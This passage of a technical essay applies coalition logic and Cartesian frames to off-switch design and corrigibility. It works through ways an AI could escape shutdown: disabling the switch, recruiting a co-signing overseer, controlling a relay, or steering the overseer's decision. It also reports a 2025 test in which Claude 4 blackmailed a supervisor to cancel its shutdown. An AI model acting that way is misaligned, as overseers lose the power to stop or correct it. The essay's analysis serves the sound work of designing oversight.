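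The two notions differ for statements that depend on several agents, because van der Hoek and colleagues hold everyone else's variables fixed. In Matching Pennies, each player sets one coin. With the other coin already set, a player can produce a match or a mismatch by turning their own, so each player controls whether the coins match under the older definition. Under Wang's definition, each has full inability, because neither can choose a side that guarantees either result. Wang's stricter notion is safer for an off switch, since the overseer may not know what the AI is doing when pressing it.

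### Full control for one side, full inability for the other

If a coalition $C$ has full control over $\varphi$, then everyone outside $C$ has full inability over $\varphi$, even acting together. Wang's proof uses regularity, the rule that two separate groups cannot guarantee opposite outcomes.

1. $C$ can force $\varphi$, so by regularity the outsiders cannot force $\neg\varphi$.
2. $C$ can also force $\neg\varphi$, so by regularity the outsiders cannot force $\varphi$.
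3. The outsiders can therefore force neither, which is full inability.

If we establish that an overseer has full control over "off", we need no separate argument to show that the AI can neither keep itself running nor turn itself off.

The converse fails in Matching Pennies, where each player has full inability and neither has full control. A badly designed switch can have the same structure. Suppose the overseer sends a stop signal on one of two radio channels while the AI jams one of them, and neither knows the other's choice. The AI switches off only if the signal is sent on the open channel, so neither the AI nor the overseer can guarantee either outcome. Proving that the AI has full inability over "off" therefore does not show whether the overseer can stop it.

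The converse does hold under $\alpha$-duality, the stronger form of regularity that the working switch satisfies. Without it, one side's position constrains the other's only in part:

- If $C$ has positive determination, the outsiders have positive determination or full inability.
- If $C$ has adverse determination, the outsiders have adverse determination or full inability.
- If $C$ has full inability, the outsiders may be in any of the four positions.

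Under Wang's action-by-action test, a coalition has full inability over $\varphi$ exactly when each of its joint actions leaves open at least one outcome where $\varphi$ is true and at least one where it is false. With the working switch, acting leaves $d$ and $o$ open, and revising leaves $r$ and $o$ open. Neither action settles whether the outcome is "off", so the AI has full inability over "off". An inspector could stop checking at the first action that settles $\varphi$, but a finding of full inability is reliable only if the inspector has listed every action the AI can take.

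### Why "the AI cannot force harm" is a weak guarantee

A simpler requirement is that the AI be unable to force some harm $\varphi$, written $\neg[\text{AI}]\varphi$ in coalition logic. *A Logic of Inability* (Wang, 2026) studies this plain inability, which does not distinguish adverse determination from full inability. The paper mentions the two-sided condition but leaves it to future work, and *Beyond Ability* later took it up.

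With the working switch, the AI cannot force its original plan. This inability alone does not prevent the harm, because the plan still goes ahead whenever the AI acts and the overseer allows it. Wang therefore warns against reading the condition as a complete safety guarantee.

Nor does it give anyone else the power to prevent the harm. Catta, Galimullin and Murano (2025), in *First-Order Coalition Logic*, devised a language that refers to single actions and allows "for every" and "there is" in any order, which makes the gap easy to see. Write $((x,y))\,\psi$ for "if the AI does $x$ and the overseer does $y$, then $\psi$ is true". The AI's inability to force $\varphi$ and the overseer's ability to prevent it are then

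$$\forall x\, \exists y\, ((x,y))\,\neg\varphi \qquad \text{and} \qquad \exists y\, \forall x\, ((x,y))\,\neg\varphi.$$

The left formula amounts to beta effectivity for the overseer, and the right one to alpha effectivity. In the jammed radio case, if $\varphi$ is "the system stays on", the left formula is true and the right one is false.

A third weakness appears when an inspector checks harms separately. An AI may be unable to force harm $p$ and unable to force harm $q$, yet able to force "$p$ or $q$". In Wang's proof, one agent has a single action, after which a second agent picks between an outcome with $p$ and an outcome with $q$. The first agent cannot choose between them but guarantees that one will happen. Suppose an AI could release data through either of two routes, but someone else's choice determined which. Proving separately for each route that the AI cannot force a leak through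 it would not prove that the AI cannot force a leak. The converse does hold, because an AI that cannot force "some leak" cannot force any particular one.

### Three candidate definitions

This section constructs its definitions from Wang's work, that of Soares and colleagues, and the theory of game forms. They are not established terms. Wang does not define corrigibility, and Soares and colleagues do not use effectivity functions. Let $H$ be the set of overseers and $N$ the set containing the AI and all the overseers.

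- **Unilateral power.** The AI's unilateral power consists of the sets in $E(\text{AI})$ that are not in $E(\emptyset)$. The subtraction removes whatever would be true of the outcome regardless of what anyone did.
- **Shared control.** This consists of the sets in $E(N)$ that are on no single member's list.
- **One-step corrigibility.** The overseers have full control over "off": both $\{o\}$ and its complement are in $E(H)$.

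With the working switch, the AI's unilateral power consists of the sets $\{d,o\}$ and $\{r,o\}$. The sets $\{d\}$ and $\{r\}$ are under shared control. The overseer can force $\{o\}$ and $\{d,r\}$, so the design is one-step corrigible.

This definition of corrigibility is stricter than the requirement in Soares and colleagues that the programmers be able to shut the system down, which corresponds to $\{o\} \in E(H)$ alone. Full control also requires that the overseers be able to guarantee the system stays on, and by Wang's theorem this excludes any AI that can turn itself off.

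Researchers disagree about whether that is desirable. Soares and colleagues want an agent to have no incentive to cause its own shutdown, and Elliott Thornley likewise requires that it not try to cause the button to be pressed. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) drops this requirement, since an agent whose actions would lead to catastrophe might do well to encourage its own shutdown. On that view, positive determination over "off" should be enough for the overseers.

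Taking away the AI's own switch may also make matters worse if the AI wants to be off. Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent might deliberately cause harm so that the programmers would press the shutdown button. The argument for full control is stronger when people depend on the system. For example, overseers may not want an AI that runs a hospital's power supply to be able to shut itself down at will.

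Nayebi includes a component in the AI's reward that is 1 if the shutdown button works and 0 if it does not, which gives the AI a reason to keep the button working. The definition by forcing describes whether the overseers have the power, but not whether the AI has a reason to preserve it.

### An AI that can disable its switch

Consider again the AI with a third choice that disconnects the switch and carries out the original plan. Call this choice "disable".

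| | Overseer allows | Overseer halts |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts | $d$ | $o$ |
| AI revises | $r$ | $o$ |
| AI disables | $d$ | $d$ |

The AI gains $\{d\}$ and also $\{d,r\}$, which is the power to keep itself running, while the overseer loses $\{o\}$. The comparison of the two designs below omits the set of all outcomes, which everyone can force.

| | Working switch | With "disable" |
|---|---|---|
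| AI's unilateral power | $\{d,o\}$, $\{r,o\}$ | $\{d\}$, $\{d,r\}$, $\{d,o\}$, $\{r,o\}$ |
| Overseer's unilateral power | $\{o\}$, $\{d,r\}$, $\{d,o\}$, $\{r,o\}$ | $\{d,r\}$, $\{d,o\}$ |
| Shared control | $\{d\}$, $\{r\}$ | $\{o\}$, $\{r\}$ |
| One-step corrigible | yes | no |

The definitions of unilateral power and corrigibility give sensible results here. With the working switch, both parties had adverse determination over the original plan. Now the AI has full control over whether the plan goes ahead, and the overseer has full inability. Both have adverse determination over "off", because either can keep the system running alone but they can only turn it off together.

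Shared control is a less reliable sign of safety. Each design has two sets under shared control, but $\{o\}$ is now one of them, so the overseer needs the AI's cooperation to shut it down. Counting the sets would miss this change. "Humans and AI share control" can mean that human approval is required or that the AI must consent to being stopped, so the phrase is informative only when the outcome is specified.

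By this definition, an AI that can disable the switch is not corrigible even if it never would. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) starts from nearly the opposite conception, on which a corrigible superintelligent agent accepts constraints that it could overcome. It considers three ways this could come about:

- The agent values accepting the constraints, which restates the alignment problem without solving it.
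- The system's architecture makes circumvention impossible however capable the agent is, which nobody has demonstrated at that level of capability.
- The agent lacks the ability to circumvent them, which contradicts the assumption that it is superintelligent.

The set $\{o\}$ stays on the overseers' list only if the architecture works or the agent is too weak to get around it. It isn't enough for the agent to accept constraints because it values them, or to conclude for itself that keeping human trust is worthwhile, a possibility the work leaves open.

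### A disable action that needs a co-signature

Designers often guard a dangerous action by requiring a second party's approval. Suppose the AI can disable the switch only with overseer 1's approval. Overseer 1 may allow, halt or co-sign, and overseer 2 may allow or halt. If the AI chooses "disable" and overseer 1 chooses "co-sign", the outcome is $d$ whatever overseer 2 does. In every other case, "disable" counts as "act", "co-sign" counts as "allow", and a halt by either overseer yields $o$.

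| | Both allow | 1 allows, 2 halts | 1 halts | 1 co-signs, 2 allows | 1 co-signs, 2 halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI acts | $d$ | $o$ | $o$ | $d$ | $o$ |
| AI revises | $r$ | $o$ | $o$ | $r$ | $o$ |
| AI disables | $d$ | $o$ | $o$ | $d$ | $d$ |

Only the bottom right cell differs from an ordinary switch that either overseer can press. The full lists are as follows.

| Coalition | Smallest sets it can force | Position on "off" |
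|---|---|---|
| AI | $\{d,o\}$, $\{r,o\}$ | full inability |
| Overseer 1 | $\{o\}$ | positive determination |
| Overseer 2 | $\{d,o\}$ | full inability |
| AI and overseer 1 | $\{d\}$, $\{o\}$ | full control |
| AI and overseer 2 | $\{o\}$ | positive determination |
| Both overseers | $\{o\}$, $\{d,r\}$ | full control |
| All three | $\{d\}$, $\{r\}$, $\{o\}$ | full control |

The AI cannot force $d$ alone, but it can with overseer 1. By regularity, overseer 2 therefore cannot force $\{r,o\}$, and so cannot force $\{o\}$ either. Overseer 2's "halt" button fails when the AI and overseer 1 work together, which is when a second overseer would be most useful.

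Forcing $d$ takes all three parties with the ordinary two-overseer switch but only two with the co-signature, and none of the three definitions reveals this problem. In both cases, the AI's unilateral power is the same two sets, the sets under shared control are $\{d\}$, $\{r\}$ and $\{d,r\}$, and the overseers as a pair have full control over "off". Shared control misses the change because it compares the group of everyone with single members and ignores the pairs in between.

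One repair is to require that each overseer can force "off" alone. We cannot require that each has full control, because if one overseer can force "off", the others cannot guarantee that the system stays on. Several independent overseers can each have at most positive determination, as in Wang's example of the emergency monitors. But even this weaker requirement rules out some reasonable designs, such as a switch that works only when two overseers turn their keys together.

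A better repair uses the dummy player from voting theory, a voter whose support never turns a losing group into a winning one. Wang adapts this to single statements by calling an agent a dummy with respect to $\varphi$ if adding the agent to a group never changes whether the group can force $\varphi$. We can then require that the overseers together can force "off" and that the AI is a dummy with respect to "off". If a group of overseers could force "off" only with the AI's help, that group's power to shut it down would depend on its cooperation.

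The co-signature design fails this test because overseer 2 cannot force "off" alone but can with the AI's help, for instance if the AI agrees to revise. The design with an unrestricted "disable" action and the jammed radio also fail. The ordinary two-overseer switch and the two-key switch pass. Like the other definitions, this one is a construction, and it concerns only one step.

Wang measures resistance to collusion by the size of the smallest coalition that can settle a matter in either direction. For "off", that size is one with or without the co-signature, because overseer 1 can always halt the system, so it does not show the difference between the two arrangements. The difference is in which coalitions can settle the matter. With the ordinary switch, either overseer can do so alone. With the co-signature, overseer 1 can still do so alone, but overseer 2 needs the AI to join.

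The co-signature also gives overseer 1 some control over who holds the power to halt. Van der Hoek and colleagues call the ability to set a variable first-order control and the ability to transfer that control to someone else second-order control. In their basic model, agents can transfer only the control they hold themselves. An extension separates the two, so that one agent may decide who controls a variable that another agent sets. They note that we might trust someone to choose on our behalf without wanting that person to pass the choice to others. Here overseer 1 can help the AI take away overseer 2's power to halt, even though that power does not belong to overseer 1.

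*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) gives a reason to expect an AI to look for such an ally. Clark considers an agent that treats its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected. Even if its goal is human welfare, the agent would achieve more of it if people were less likely to override it. The agent may give up very little of its goal by winning over the few people who hold the veto, because they are a tiny share of everyone whose welfare counts. Clark's result depends on assumptions about how the agent adds up welfare, and it does not apply to an agent that values oversight as a source of correction. But the result suggests that a co-signature is weak protection if the AI can influence the person who signs.

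### Should a contained AI be able to guarantee safety?

Wang proposes that a contained AI should have full inability over critical safety variables, such as whether it breaches its confinement, so that it cannot bargain by offering to guarantee safety.

Thorstad recounts a test in which an AI used a different kind of leverage. In the experiment, which Anthropic reported in 2025, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails. It could infer from them that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. It could make this threat without any control over the switch, because it could disclose something the supervisor wanted to keep secret. Making an AI fully unable to control "off" is therefore not enough to rule out leverage. The requirement would have to cover everything that might induce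 an overseer to give way.

Full inability over many variables would leave the AI with very little to do. With the working switch, the AI has adverse determination over the original plan because it can revise that plan. We could remove this power by giving the overseer another option, "carry out the plan regardless". But an overseer who can do that hardly needs the AI, and the AI could no longer refuse to take part in a dangerous plan. Refusal is a one-sided power, as is an AI monitor's power to trigger an emergency shutdown. A monitor with full inability over the shutdown would be useless. Thorstad argues that existing technical solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax", meaning a loss in performance. Full inability over many variables would also reduce performance, and in the monitor's case it would reduce safety too.

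Wang acknowledges that full inability does not ensure that a safety condition holds, and recommends combining it with positive powers for trusted supervisors, constraints from the environment or outside verification.

If the supervisors can guarantee that no breach occurs, regularity implies that the AI cannot force one. Full inability then adds only that the AI cannot guarantee safety. This removes a backup but little leverage, since the supervisors do not need the AI's guarantee. If the supervisors cannot guarantee safety, the AI's leverage may be considerable, but taking away its power could leave nobody able to guarantee safety. In both cases, it seems better to start by giving the supervisors the power to prevent a breach than by taking that power from the AI.

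The argument for full inability is strongest when the supervisors have a guarantee but using it has serious drawbacks. Suppose they can prevent a breach only by shutting down a service that many people rely on, while the AI can prevent one with no drawbacks. The AI then has bargaining power, even though both sides can force the same result. An effectivity function doesn't show this because it records only what each side can force, without the drawbacks of doing so.

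Full inability has an advantage for inspectors, who can verify it across a range of increasingly broad events by checking only the narrowest and the broadest. Suppose an inspector is concerned about three events: a breach that reaches the public internet, one that reaches any outside network, and one of any kind. Wang proves that an AI with full inability over the first and third also has full inability over the second. If it could force a breach to an outside network, it could force a breach of some kind. If it could guarantee that no breach reached an outside network, it could guarantee that none reached the public internet.

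## When one party's acts change what another can or will do

Every table so far has an outcome in every cell. The AI picks a row, the overseer picks a column, and neither party's choice affects the other's options or decision. But an AI may hold a resource that its overseer needs to act, or it may write the report that the overseer reads before deciding. Logicians have ways to represent influence on someone's options, but influence on their decision is much harder to represent.

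### The case against three assumptions

Standard models of coalition logic assume seriality, independence and determinism. In *A minimal coalition logic*, Li and Ju (2024) use everyday examples to argue against all three assumptions.

A game of rock-paper-scissors violates seriality because the players have no moves left once someone has won. Modelers can avoid the problem by giving finished players a single action, "do nothing", and Li and Ju accept that this seems harmless. Their own models still need this action for an AI that is switched off while its overseer keeps working, because in those models, if one agent has no available action at some state, no agent does.

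Independence fails for two people in a room with one chair, since either can sit but not both at once. It fails in the same way in Sergot's example of two people beside a narrow doorway. Li and Ju call an action conditionally available if an agent's ability to perform it depends on what others do at the same moment.

A defender of independence can redescribe these actions as attempts, since two people can always both try to sit. Li and Ju object that every combination of actions would then be available, but it makes perfect sense to say that the two cannot sit at the same time. They add that the result of both trying seems undetermined, so this defense puts determinism in doubt.

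Determinism fails when the same actions can end in different ways, as when two players throw dice or someone tilts a table with a vase on it. Treating the environment as one more agent restores determinism. Li and Ju accept this for something like rain, but find it strange in the case of a vase that breaks after two people throw it out of a window, because nature does not seem to have done anything. The strangeness matters little for safety, because a guarantee has to cover every possible result, whatever we call the cause.

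Li and Ju's minimal coalition logic drops all three assumptions. It keeps liveness, so no coalition can force the impossible. It also keeps two other rules. Whoever can force a result can force anything that necessarily follows from it, and a coalition keeps its powers when it gains members. The earlier proof of the second rule used superadditivity, which the minimal logic drops, so Li and Ju make the rule a separate axiom. The rule still holds because any action a coalition can take is compatible with some action by the new members, and their taking part can only narrow the possible results. Li and Ju prove that their axioms yield every sentence that is true in all their models.

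They also ask whether ordinary coalition logic could imitate the absence of these assumptions. It can imitate a lack of seriality by labeling finished states, and a lack of determinism by adding an agent for the environment. They know of no natural way to imitate a lack of independence.

In *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames*, Chen, Ju and Ågotnes (2026) determine, for any finite number of agents, which lists of powers are possible when independence is not assumed. For alpha powers, assuming independence adds one condition, superadditivity.

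### A halt that works only if the AI waits

Suppose an AI is about to send a large bank transfer. It can send the money or wait, and the overseer can watch or halt the system. Sending locks the overseer's console, so the overseer cannot halt the system at that moment, and halting cuts the AI's connection to the bank, so the AI cannot send. The possible outcomes are that the transfer goes through ($t$), the AI is still waiting ($w$), or the system is off ($o$).

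| | Overseer watches | Overseer halts |
|---|---|---|
| AI sends | $t$ | impossible |
| AI waits | $w$ | $o$ |

If conditionally available actions count, the AI can force $\{t\}$ by sending and the overseer can force $\{o\}$ by halting. Superadditivity would then let them jointly force $\{t\} \cap \{o\}$, but this set is empty and liveness rules out forcing it, so superadditivity fails. Regularity fails too, since each party can force an outcome that excludes the other's. In one of Li and Ju's examples, which has the same structure, two men are trapped in a laboratory with only one gas mask and a container of toxic gas that may leak. Either man can ensure his own survival by putting on the mask, but they cannot ensure that both survive.

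The transfer design satisfies one-step corrigibility because the overseer can force $\{o\}$ by halting and $\{t,w\}$ by watching. It also satisfies the stricter condition that the AI be a dummy with respect to "off", because adding the AI to a group never changes whether the group can force "off". But the overseer can halt the system only if the AI happens not to send.

An inspector can expose the fault by treating both actions as attempts and asking what happens when they occur together. If the halt takes priority, the missing outcome is $o$, and only the overseer's guarantee holds. If the transfer takes priority, the missing outcome is $t$, and only the AI's guarantee holds. If the result depends on whose signal arrives first, neither guarantee holds. Li and Ju are right that "trying" is a poor account of what people can do, but it is useful for inspecting a switch. Alternatively, the inspector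 can count an action as forcing an outcome only if the agent can take it whatever the others do. By that rule the overseer cannot force $\{o\}$, and the design fails both tests.

An agent's options can also change from one moment to the next. Van der Hoek and colleagues called it unrealistic to assume that powers are static. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) extends a standard logic of strategic ability with operators that grant actions to agents or revoke them. In one example, two robots carry an oxygen tank around a circle of three areas: a salon, a warm balcony and the room of a patient, Bob. The tank moves only if both robots go the same way. The first robot can go left or right, but the second can only go left, so from the salon they reach Bob in two steps, via the balcony. If the second robot gains the action "right", they can reach him in one step. If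 the first robot also loses "left" everywhere except in Bob's room, the tank cannot enter the balcony before it reaches Bob.

An AI that disables its off switch in effect revokes the overseer's action "halt". In Galimullin and colleagues' language, however, no agent can grant or revoke actions; those changes come from outside the model. An inspector can use the language to work out what an overseer could still force after losing "halt", but not whether the AI could cause that loss. To check whether it could, the inspector has to include "disable" among the AI's own actions, leading to a state where the overseer has fewer options.

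### Cartesian frames

A game form starts with a fixed list of agents, but when an AI runs on the same machines and networks as its overseer's tools, it may be unclear where one agent ends and the other begins. Scott Garrabrant's 2020 post *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* treats the division between an agent and its environment as something we impose on the world and can redraw.

A Cartesian frame over a set $W$ of possible worlds consists of a set $A$ of options for the agent, a set $E$ of ways the environment could be, and a function that gives a world $a \cdot e$ for every $a$ in $A$ and $e$ in $E$. We can write it as a matrix with the agent's options as rows, the environment's as columns, and worlds as entries. Other people and their choices belong to the environment. Garrabrant (2020), in *Controllables and Observables, Revisited*, uses the following definitions for a set of worlds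 $S$:

- $S$ is ensurable if there is an $a$ such that, for every $e$, $a \cdot e \in S$.
- $S$ is preventable if there is an $a$ such that, for every $e$, $a \cdot e \notin S$.
- $S$ is controllable if it is both ensurable and preventable.

If the rows of a Cartesian frame are a coalition's joint choices and the columns are everyone else's, "ensurable" has the same definition as forcing. The ensurable sets are therefore the alpha powers of an agent or coalition against the rest, and a controllable set is one over which the agent has full control. Cartesian frames also share the independence assumption, because every combination of a row and a column must produce a world, so the bank transfer with its impossible cell is not a Cartesian frame.

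In Garrabrant's simplest example, an agent chooses whether to carry an umbrella, and the weather is either rainy or sunny. The agent controls whether it has an umbrella. Garrabrant then adds a third column, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. The meteor world now appears in every row, so every ensurable set contains it and no preventable set does. No set is both ensurable and preventable, so the agent no longer controls anything, although it can still ensure that it has an umbrella if there is no meteor.

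The same thing happens to an off switch if we add a column for a power failure that turns the system off whatever anyone does. The overseer can still force "off" but can no longer force "on", so the design is no longer corrigible under the definition that requires full control. That seems wrong, since the switch is as good as before. Garrabrant's "assume" operation handles such cases by deleting columns. If we assume the power stays on, the overseer has full control over "off". A definition of corrigibility that requires full control should state such assumptions.

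### Why an agent cannot observe what it controls

In a Cartesian frame, an agent can observe a fact if it can adapt its choice to that fact. A set $S$ is observable if, for any two options $a_0$ and $a_1$, the agent also has an option that gives the same world as $a_0$ whenever the resulting world is in $S$, and the same world as $a_1$ otherwise. For example, an agent that can look at the sky before leaving home can carry an umbrella only if it rains, or only if it is sunny, so it can observe whether it is raining.

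To apply this to the off switch, we have to split the outcome $o$ in two. Let $o_d$ be the world in which the overseer halts the AI while it is acting on its plan, and $o_r$ the world in which the overseer halts it while it is revising.

| | AI acts | AI revises |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer always allows | $d$ | $r$ |
| Overseer always halts | $o_d$ | $o_r$ |
| Overseer halts only if the AI acts | $o_d$ | $r$ |
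| Overseer halts only if the AI revises | $d$ | $o_r$ |

An overseer who sees the AI's choice has all four rows and can observe whether the AI acts, which is the set $\{d, o_d\}$. An overseer who decides without looking has only the top two rows and cannot observe this. The two overseers' alpha powers were identical when the only outcomes were $d$, $r$ and $o$, but they differ in the more detailed worlds. The informed overseer can force $\{o_d, r\}$, in which the original plan never succeeds and a revision always goes through, and the uninformed overseer cannot. A list of guarantees can therefore distinguish informed from uninformed oversight, provided the outcomes include what the AI was doing when the overseer halted it.

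Garrabrant proves that an agent cannot both control and observe the same fact if the environment has at least one possible state.

1. Suppose the agent controls $S$. It then has an option $a_0$ that always leads outside $S$ and an option $a_1$ that always leads into $S$.
2. Suppose it also observes $S$. It then has an option $a$ that matches $a_0$ in worlds inside $S$ and $a_1$ in worlds outside $S$.
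3. If $a$ leads into $S$, it gives the same world as $a_0$, which is outside $S$. If $a$ leads outside $S$, it gives the same world as $a_1$, which is inside $S$.
4. Both cases are contradictory, so the agent has no such option.

An overseer who controls whether the system is off cannot adopt the policy "halt it if and only if it stays on", because the overseer's own choice determines whether it stays on. The overseer can check a status light afterward, but by then the choice has already been made.

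Garrabrant also proves that if an agent can observe $S$, each column of its matrix lies either wholly inside $S$ or wholly outside it, so the agent's choice doesn't affect whether $S$ happens. For example, if an AI can observe the overseer's objection in this sense, none of the AI's options in that frame affects whether the overseer objects. An AI whose arguments could change the overseer's mind therefore cannot observe the objection in this sense. It can do so once the discussion is over, in a new frame that covers only what the AI does next.

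This result gives a formal test of whether an AI can influence a verdict, though Garrabrant does not use it that way. It would be too strict as a test of manipulation, because an AI that could warn its overseer of a real danger would fail it, and so would one that could lie.

### Redrawing the boundary

Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, develop a theory of subagents, which are agents that exist within or arise from other agents. A sales department is a subagent of a corporation, and so is an assistant who works in that department. They distinguish two forms:

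- An additive subagent faces the same environment as the original agent but has fewer options. A driver who can take the seaside road, the highway or a country road becomes one by committing not to take the country road.
- A multiplicative subagent is like one member of a team. The other members' choices move into its environment.

Every subagent comes from combining these two operations. The original agent first commits to some of its options, and the subagent is then one member of the team that remains.

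If an AI that can disable its switch commits not to use "disable", its matrix loses a row, and the overseer's matrix, where the AI's options are columns, loses a column. Removing columns never takes away an ensurable set and may add some, and here it lets the overseer ensure $\{o\}$ again. The matrices change in the same way when an analyst merely assumes that the AI will not use "disable", so the overseer's guarantee is only as reliable as whatever makes the AI keep its commitment.

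The team operation lets us move a component from one side of the boundary to the other. Suppose the overseer's halt signal passes through a software relay, which either forwards or drops it. The system turns off if the overseer sends the signal and the relay forwards it. What the overseer and the system can each force depends on whose team includes the relay.

| Relay counted as part of | Overseer's side can force "off" | AI's side can force "on" |
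|---|---|---|
| the overseer's side | yes | no |
| the AI's side | no | yes |
| neither side | no | no |

All three rows describe the same equipment, so we can't use mathematics to choose between them. The second row is the prudent choice if the AI maintains the relay's code or can persuade the technician who does. A safety claim such as "the overseer can force a shutdown" should therefore name every component it counts as part of the overseer.

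### An overseer whose decision the AI has shaped

When the boundary moves, the component under the AI's influence could be the overseer's own judgment. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* takes an agent's free choice among its options as basic, as do the related "stit" ("sees to it that") logics. *Neighbourhood semantics and axioms for strategic fragment of classical stit logic* (2022) explains that independence in these logics means no agent can deprive others of their available choices. *A Neutral Temporal Deontic STIT Logic* (2019) also assumes that an agent cannot influence what all the others choose, so the agent can treat their choices like a state of nature.

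Manipulation influences which option the overseer chooses without changing the options available. The overseer's list therefore still contains $\{o\}$, as it did when the AI talked the overseer out of pressing the button. The AI's list does not grow either, because to force a result the AI must be able to secure it against every choice the overseer could make, including those the AI has made sure the overseer will not make.

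*Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, an essay by an alignment researcher, gives reasons to doubt that anyone can write a clause forbidding manipulation, which might otherwise fix this problem. People ordinarily think someone was manipulated if their action traces back to another person's will instead of their own. If Bob lies about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, the press seems to be Bob's doing. According to the essay, this treats a person's will as something that has no causes. But even people's deepest desires depend on their biology, their circumstances and what others have told them. The better an AI can predict how its overseer will respond to each remark, the less sense it makes to ask whether a decision was really the overseer's own.

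The essay considers several substitutes for the intuitive idea:

- We could compare the overseer's values with what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. But true information also changes what people want, so this penalizes good advice along with manipulation.
- We could require the AI not to care what the overseer ends up believing. But an AI that does not care whether people understand it will be bad at explaining anything new or difficult, and the essay counts such explanations among the most important uses of advanced AI.
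- We could have the AI learn from people which kinds of influence they approve of. But an AI might gradually shift those standards, and people already tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't.

The essay also dismisses attainable utility preservation, a method that penalizes an AI for changing how well various goals could be achieved, because this method too assumes that agents choose freely. The essay does not discuss effectivity functions, but the same complaint applies to them. Its author guesses that neither manipulation nor corrigibility has a precise definition useful for alignment.

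One commenter on the essay argues that such a definition probably does exist. A general intelligence solves problems by splitting them into subproblems, and if the parts working on these could overwrite one another's goals, it could not carry out complicated plans. The commenter concludes that any capable mind must contain some working form of non-manipulation. The essay's author replies that human thought does not consist of separate modules, and that people keep their larger goal in the background while they work on a smaller one. The commenter answers that people often lose sight of the larger goal. Even if the commenter is right, the argument shows only that there is something to define, without supplying the definition.

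The objection undermines the inference from "the overseer can stop the system" to "the overseer will stop it when there is reason to", but it does not undermine every statement about forcing. "If the overseer presses the button, the system turns off" can be true whatever led the overseer to press it or not. Li and Ju similarly say that an action can be available to people who do not know about it or do not want to perform it.

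The most promising reply is to treat the AI's messages as moves in the game and the overseer's reactions as part of the rules. The following construction uses the theory of game forms. Suppose the AI chooses between acting and revising, and also sends either a plain report or a reassuring one. A response rule specifies whether the overseer allows or halts after each report. If the overseer is free to adopt any such rule, including "halt whatever the report", the AI cannot force the system to stay on. Now suppose the overseer always halts after a plain report and always allows after a reassuring one. The AI can then force $\{d\}$, $\{r\}$ or $\{o\}$, so it has full control over "off".

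Between these extremes, let $R$ be the set of response rules that the overseer might realistically follow. The AI can force the outcome into $X$ by persuasion if it has an action $a$ and a message $m$ such that

$$\text{for every } \rho \in R, \quad g(a, \rho(m)) \in X.$$

This is the definition of forcing with the overseer's realistic responses in place of its free choices. Models of this kind exist for simpler settings. In the influence games of *Strategic disclosure of opinions on a social network* (2016), agents on a network pursue goals, and each aggregates opinions by a fixed procedure.

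The procedures are given in those games, but nobody has a complete list of the ways a person might respond to a persuasive AI. Leaving a rule out of $R$ can make the AI look more powerful than it is, and including an unrealistic rule can hide a real power to persuade. The set of possible messages is just as open-ended. The model also doesn't separate advice from manipulation. By this definition, an AI can force an outcome by reporting a real fault to prevent a disaster or by lying to get its way. We could mark each message as true or false and check whether the AI needs a false one to get the result. This would catch outright lies, but an AI can also mislead people by choosing which truths to tell them.

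The reply also reduces what the overseer can force. As $R$ shrinks to the single rule that a particular person follows, the AI's power grows to cover everything its messages can bring about, and the overseer can force only the outcomes that were going to happen anyway. This is the formal counterpart of the essay's claim that people seem to have less agency the better one can predict them. One practical defense is to give a second person a halt button and keep the AI's messages from reaching that person. The AI then can't talk this person out of pressing the button, but it also can't warn them about a danger that only it has noticed.

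## Theorems on forcing over many steps

An overseer with a halt button may be able to stop an AI now but unable to keep that ability while the AI does its job. Over months of operation, one decision can determine whether the button still works when the next one is made, and a list of what each party can force in a single round does not show this. To study such cases, logicians link many one-round games into a longer one.

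### Linking one-round games

*The temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games* (Enqvist and Goranko, 2022) defines concurrent game models, which have a set of states and a game form for each state. In each round, all agents choose at the same time, and the outcome is a state where they choose again.

Suppose an AI starts in state $s_0$, where its off switch works. It can do its work or disconnect the switch, and the overseer can let the AI continue or halt it. In state $s_1$ the AI is running with the switch disconnected.

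| State | AI's choice | Overseer allows | Overseer halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_0$ | work | $s_0$ | off |
| $s_0$ | disconnect | $s_1$ | off |
| $s_1$ | either | $s_1$ | $s_1$ |
| off | either | off | off |

A strategy specifies what an agent will do at every point. A strategy with perfect recall may depend on everything that has happened so far, while a memoryless strategy depends only on the current state. Each joint strategy of a coalition allows a set of possible histories, because the history also depends on what the other agents do.

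Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman developed alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) for statements about such strategies. Galimullin, Mittelmann and colleagues (2025), in *Changing the Rules of the Game*, explain its operators in plain words:

- $\langle\!\langle C \rangle\!\rangle X\varphi$: $C$ can ensure that $\varphi$ is true at the next state. This is $[C]\varphi$ in coalition logic.
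- $\langle\!\langle C \rangle\!\rangle F\varphi$: $C$ can eventually make $\varphi$ true.
- $\langle\!\langle C \rangle\!\rangle G\varphi$: $C$ can make sure that $\varphi$ is always true.
- $\langle\!\langle C \rangle\!\rangle \psi U\varphi$: $C$ can bring about $\varphi$ while keeping $\psi$ true until then.

*State and Path Coalition Effectivity Models for Logics of Multi-Player Games* (Goranko and Jamroga, 2012) gives an example in which two players move a token around a triangular board. In each round, each player pushes or waits. Player 1 pushes to the right, player 2 pushes to the left, and two pushes cancel out. Neither player alone can ensure that the token ever reaches another corner, but each can keep it away from one of the other corners forever. To keep it away from the right corner, player 1 waits while the token is at its starting corner, so it either stays there or moves left.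 While the token is at the left corner, player 1 pushes, so it either stays there or moves back to the start.

In the AI example, the overseer can ensure "off" at the next state from $s_0$ but not from $s_1$. The AI cannot ensure that it reaches $s_1$, because the overseer can halt it first. Disconnection therefore requires both parties, but this offers little protection, because an overseer who wants any work done must let the AI continue.

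### Computing what a coalition can keep true

To find the states from which a coalition $C$ can keep $\varphi$ true forever, we start with all the states where $\varphi$ is true. We remove every state where $C$ has no choice that guarantees the next state is still in the set, and repeat this until nothing more drops out. If $E_q$ is the effectivity function at state $q$, the calculation is

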